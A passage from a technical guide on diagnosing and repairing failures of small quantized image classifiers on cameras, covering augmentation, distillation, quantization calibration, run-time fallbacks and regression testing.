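| Fault in preprocessing | The integer model is right on the workstation's version of the image and wrong on the array saved from the device | Correct the device's code |
| Unsuitable quantization ranges | On the same array, the original model is right and the compressed model is wrong | Set the ranges again with better images |
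| Missing training condition | The original model is wrong too, and training on examples of the condition fixes new images of it | Collect or generate more examples |
| Too little capacity | The original model still gets many of the examples wrong after training on them, while a larger network learns them | Train the small network differently, enlarge it or add a fallback |

Several faults may be present at once, so the tester needs to check more than one image. Suppose the tester runs the checks on 60 low-sun failures. Correct preprocessing fixes 6 of them, and the original model classifies another 9 correctly. The tester can then expect new quantization ranges to repair at most those 9. The remaining 45 need more training or a fallback.

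### Why augmentation can hurt a small network

Augmentation is the usual remedy for a missing condition, but it makes training harder because the network has to give the same answer for many versions of each photograph. Large networks tend to memorise the training images and do worse on new ones (overfitting), and varied images counteract this. A very small network may be unable to fit even the training images (underfitting).

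*Déjà Vu* (2018) measured the extra load by training networks to recognise which images belonged to a chosen set. Mirroring an image and shifting it by up to one pixel in each direction gives 18 versions. Having to treat all 18 alike reduced the number of images a network could memorise.

Cai, Gan and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Network Augmentation for Tiny Deep Learning*. They trained a large and a very small network on ImageNet with several methods meant to prevent overfitting, including Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels; AutoAugment, which applies an automatically chosen set of image changes; and DropBlock, which switches off patches of values inside the network.

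| Training method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.8% | 52.4% |
| Mixup | 77.9% | 51.7% |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 51.0% |
| DropBlock | 78.4% | 48.7% |
| NetAug | 76.5% | 53.7% |

All three standard methods helped the large network and hurt the small one. The small network has 34 times fewer parameters than the large one. Cai and colleagues describe it as 174 times smaller, referring to computation.

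Their own method, NetAug, enlarges the network during training instead of varying the data. It places the small network inside wider ones that share its weights, and trains it to work both alone and as part of them:

total loss = L(small network) + α × L(small network inside a wider one)

L is the usual training loss, and α is the weight of the second term, set to 1. Each training step uses one randomly chosen wider network. Training took about 17% longer. The device runs only the small network, so its speed and memory use don't change. NetAug raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the training images but slightly lowered it on new ones, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

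These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, so they don't show that augmentation makes small networks worse in fog or low light. Underfitting also depends on the task, and a network too small to fit 1,000 classes well may be large enough to detect only people. Sarkar's network of about 430,000 parameters, for instance, improved greatly when trained on more varied images.

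A developer can check for underfitting by comparing accuracy on unaltered training images with accuracy on new ones. Scores of 97% and 85% suggest overfitting, so augmentation is worth trying. Scores of 84% and 83% suggest that the network has too little capacity or needs longer training.

Augmentation can make a model more robust even when it lowers clean accuracy. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared five augmentation methods, and all five lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, by 0.15 to 15.1 points. PixMix lowered it by 2.6 points but made the model more robust. StyleAug, which changes the style of an image, lowered both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-100. Because robustness can rise or fall when clean accuracy drops, the developer has to measure both.

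For a small network, it makes sense to add only the condition that the diagnosis identified, and to add it to a small share of the training images at first. General-purpose noise is a poor substitute. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) cites earlier findings that training with noise helps mainly against other fine-grained corruptions, so it would do little against fog or glare. The paper also cites evidence that adding the noise in patches avoids a loss of accuracy.

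### Distillation for small networks

Distillation gives a small network more guidance without making the images harder. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it raised MobileNetV2-Tiny's accuracy from 51.7% to 52.8% after a shorter training run. NetAug alone reached 53.3%, and the two together reached 54.4%. *NetDistiller* (2023) combined them by using NetAug's wider network as the teacher, and scored 2.3 points higher than NetAug on a small MobileNetV3. *NetBooster* (2023) expands the network for training and then contracts it again.

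These gains don't always carry over to another task. Distillation improved the ImageNet accuracy of another small network by 0.7 points, but after further training on photographs of pets, the distilled network scored 80.3%, compared with 81.9% for the same network trained without distillation.

To repair failures in a condition such as dusk, the developer could give the teacher the original photograph and the student a darkened copy, and train the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher then doesn't have to recognise people in the dark. The developer would have to test whether this reduces a very small network's clean accuracy less than ordinary augmentation does.

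### How one bright image coarsens every step

If the original model is right and the compressed one is wrong, the calibration data are a likely cause. These are the sample inputs that the conversion software runs through the network to find the range of values in each layer. *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers usually draw these inputs at random from the training set, while companies collect real-world data.

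Suppose the values in one layer lie between −6 and 6 for every calibration image except one, in which the sun's reflection produces a value of 60. With a zero point of 0, the step is the largest allowed value divided by 127. The developer can keep the limit at 6, raise it to 60 or choose something in between:

| Limit | Step | Integers for 1.30 and 1.60 | What 60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.047 | 28 and 34 | 6 |
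| 9.7 | 0.076 | 17 and 21 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 3 and 3 | 60 |

With a limit of 60, the layer represents 1.30 and 1.60 as the same value in every image, including those without sun. Lowering the limit to 6 preserves precision in ordinary images but cuts the reflection's value by 90%.

The simplest software sets the limit at the largest observed value, which here is 60. Other software chooses the limit that gives the smallest average squared error, which is about 9.7 if one value in a million is 60 and the rest lie within 6. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the second method raised the average accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet-20 from 79.6% to 88.1%, and the accuracy of one class from 64.9% to 88.8%. The average gain for a 6-bit MobileNetV2 was only 0.5 points, so the choice probably matters even less at 8 bits.

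Some software avoids fixed limits by calculating the range separately for each image, as in the plant-health model. The reflection then makes the steps coarser only in the image that contains it, but the developer is trying to repair that image. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) looks for warning signs of severe failures after this kind of conversion. It compares two networks under blur, noise and other perturbations because their accuracy on unaltered images is nearly the same (88.17% and 88.09%).

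### Choosing calibration images

Adding more images of the same kind helps little with rare conditions. Yuan and colleagues repeated the conversion 50 times with different random samples and found that using more than 32 images hardly stabilised the accuracy of individual classes. Even with 1,024 images, the accuracy of one ImageNet class varied with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, or between one and two of its 50 test images. *LoopQuant* (2026) found similarly small effects in quantized language models. Perplexity, a measure of prediction quality, varied by less than 0.05 between 32 and 512 samples.

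Changing the mix of calibration images has less predictable effects. When Yuan and colleagues drew half of the images from one class, average accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on some classes rose or fell noticeably. The favoured class did not always improve, so a developer can't assume that adding low-sun images will improve accuracy in low sun. Replacing some of the images with random noise lowered average accuracy and hurt certain classes more than others.

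Two other studies altered real calibration images. *MetaAug* (2024) trained a network to modify them and reports improving on an earlier method by 7.6% with 32 images and 4.6% with 64, so variety seems to help when there are few images. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) corrupted the images used to decide how many bits each layer of an image-denoising network should get. The paper's method made almost the same choices as it had with uncorrupted images, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 for two kinds of corruption. The correlations for a competing method, CLADO, were only 0.06 and 0.31, and the resulting network was up to 7.5 dB worse than the one from the paper's method. These results are for clean images, so they don't show whether calibrating with dark photographs improves accuracy in the dark.

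Recalibrating a small model requires no retraining and usually takes minutes. The developer can convert the camera's model once with 100 ordinary photographs and once with 80 ordinary and 20 low-sun ones, then compare flips on separate images of both kinds. If low-sun flips fall from 9% to 4% and daylight flips stay at 0.3%, the new ranges are worth keeping.

Another approach adjusts the values while the model runs. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) found that corrupted images change how often a quantized vision transformer, a type of image network, uses each integer. Its method reversed 47% of this change on average, and 59% for Gaussian noise, while some other adaptation methods made the change larger. These percentages measure the recovery in integer use, not in accuracy. A microcontroller may also be too slow for the extra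 computation.

If no set of ranges works, the developer can try quantization-aware training, but its benefit depends on the conversion software. Hu and colleagues measured how much 8-bit conversion changed a ResNet-20's accuracy, averaged over ordinary and corrupted test sets. With this training, the average change fell from 0.89 to 0.05 points in Apple's Core ML, but rose from 0.20 to 0.77 points in TensorFlow Lite.

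### Noise in synthetic training images

Sometimes the developer has the original model but not the training data, for example because the photographs are private. Zero-shot quantization trains the quantized model on synthetic images instead. The software makes these by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the original network assigns each image to a chosen class and the network's internal values have the same averages and spread as they did for real photographs.

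Kim, Kim and Kang (2025), in *SYNQ*, found that such images keep much more fine-grained noise than real photographs. Their method, SynQ, makes three changes:

- It smooths the images with a filter that weakens fine detail.
- It trains the quantized network to rely on the same regions of the image as the original.
- For images that the original finds difficult, it drops the assigned class and uses only the original's output probabilities.

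They tested each change on a ResNet-18 with 3-bit numbers, whose full-precision version has an accuracy of 71.5%.

| Changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.6% |
| Filter only | 49.4% |
| Matching image regions only | 48.3% |
| Output probabilities for difficult images only | 46.4% |
| All three | 52.0% |

The filter helped most. SynQ's advantage over the best earlier method was smaller, at 1.7 points, and fell to 0.2 points with 4-bit numbers. On four vision transformers with 8-bit numbers, SynQ beat an earlier method by an average of 0.4 points, so a developer of an INT8 model should expect little from the filter. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary photographs.

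The finding still matters for repairs that use rendered or generated scenes, because a network can adapt to the generator's texture as well as to low sun. The developer can compare the amount of fine detail in synthetic and real images before training. A smoothing filter also needs care, since Kim and colleagues found that smoothing too strongly removed information the network needed and sharply reduced accuracy.

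### Handling uncertain images at run time

When the network is too small to handle a condition, the rest of the product can sometimes compensate. The camera can report "uncertain", take another picture, or send the image to a larger model. All three require a margin limit below which the camera doesn't use the network's answer.

The developer has to set this limit on the compressed model. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), a study of vision-language models, found that converting a model without retraining generally makes its old confidence scale obsolete. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that compression can't change the answer if it moves every score by less than half the margin. So if no score moved by more than 0.15 in testing, compression won't change an answer with a margin above 0.3, at least on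 images like those tested. A large margin doesn't rule out errors that the original model also makes.

Abstaining uses almost no energy, but someone has to decide what the product does when the model abstains. For example, an entrance light can stay on, while an alarm can't ignore every uncertain picture.

Taking another picture helps only if the cause of the error changes between pictures. Suppose sensor noise independently causes an error in 10% of pictures at dusk. A majority vote over three pictures is then wrong 2.8% of the time and takes an extra 0.4 seconds to process. In low sun, all three pictures show the same glare, so the vote will usually repeat the error. Waiting two minutes would help, but the person would have left by then.

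A larger model on a server can correct more errors, but using it takes more energy and time. Suppose the camera takes 8,640 pictures a day and uses 0.06 joules to process each one. Connecting to the server and sending a picture uses 1 joule and takes 2 seconds.

| Pictures sent | Energy per day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 518 J | 0.2 seconds |
| 3% | 778 J | 0.26 seconds |
| 20% | 2,246 J | 0.6 seconds |

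Sending 3% of the pictures to a server increases energy use by half, and sending 20%, as might happen in a dark winter week, more than quadruples it. The average delay is also misleading, because each uncertain picture takes 2.2 seconds. Sending pictures also gives up some of the privacy that justified running the model on the device. Hu and colleagues suggest combining several quantized models instead, but acknowledge that this needs more storage.

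None of these fallbacks catches a confident error. If the model fails on 30% of low-sun images but has a small margin on only two thirds of those failures, the camera still reports a wrong answer on 10% of all low-sun images.

### Keeping some failures out of the repair

Retraining on known failures can fix them without making the model more reliable. Hu and colleagues added flips to the training data, retrained the original models, quantized them again and counted the flips on the ordinary test set.

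| Model | Flips before | Flips after | Old flips that remained | New flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network, small photographs | 540 | 401 | 47 | 354 |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 536 | 480 | 100 | 380 |
| ResNet-50, wildlife cameras | 469 | 462 | 24 | 438 |

Retraining removed 445 of the wildlife model's 469 flips, but those flips were among the images it had just trained on, so their removal is little evidence of how the model would do on new images. Retraining also introduced 438 new flips, and DREPAIR had a similar side effect.

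Before starting a repair, the developer should therefore divide the material into two parts:

| Used for the repair | Kept for the retest |
|---|---|
| Low sun from a renderer | Low sun from a diffusion model and in real photographs |
| Photographs from six entrances | Photographs from two other entrances |
| Low sun and dusk | Car headlights and reflections from wet ground |

Every altered copy of a photograph has to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data as the original. If the repaired model handles rendered sun but still fails on sun generated by the diffusion model and on real photographs, it has probably learned how the renderer draws the sun. Testing the model on headlights shows whether the repair also helps with a related failure that the developer did not train for.

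### Counting what the repair breaks

The retest has to run on the deployed artifact, because retraining changes the values in every layer and the developer has to calibrate and convert the model again. The tester gives the old and new versions the same images and counts both the repaired inputs and the newly broken ones:

| Images kept for the retest | Repaired | Newly broken | Change in accuracy |
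|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real low-sun images | 16 | 4 | +12 points |
| 10,000 ordinary images | 30 | 55 | −0.25 points |

The repair looks successful in low sun, but low sun appears in only 0.1% of images. For every 10,000 images in use, the repair prevents about 1.2 errors in low sun and adds about 25 in ordinary conditions. A split of 30 to 55 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the increase in ordinary conditions is probably real. The developer should reject this version unless errors in low sun are far more serious than others.

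Retraining changes some of a model's answers even without new images. As a control, the developer can retrain the old model on the old data for the same number of steps, using several random seeds for both the control and the repaired model. If the control also starts getting about 50 ordinary images wrong, the low-sun photographs did not cause the new errors, and a different seed or a gentler training schedule may avoid most of them.

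### A permanent set of past failures

Each confirmed failure belongs in a small permanent test set, along with its label, the perturbation settings and random seed, and the model version that failed. At 0.2 seconds per query, 200 such images take 40 seconds on the camera, so the developer can run them before every release. This includes releases that change only the runtime, the compiler or the camera's image processing, since any of these changes can bring back an old failure even if the model hasn't changed. The set should also include a few ordinary images that the model has always classified correctly, to catch faults that affect every image.

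The images in this set must stay out of the training data. If the developer needs one of them to repair the model, a different photograph of the same condition can replace it in the test set. The set also becomes less informative with use. A developer who tries ten repairs and keeps the one that scores best on these 200 images has partly fitted the model to them. The developer can reduce this problem by adding new failures from cameras in use and by keeping a second set to run only before a release.
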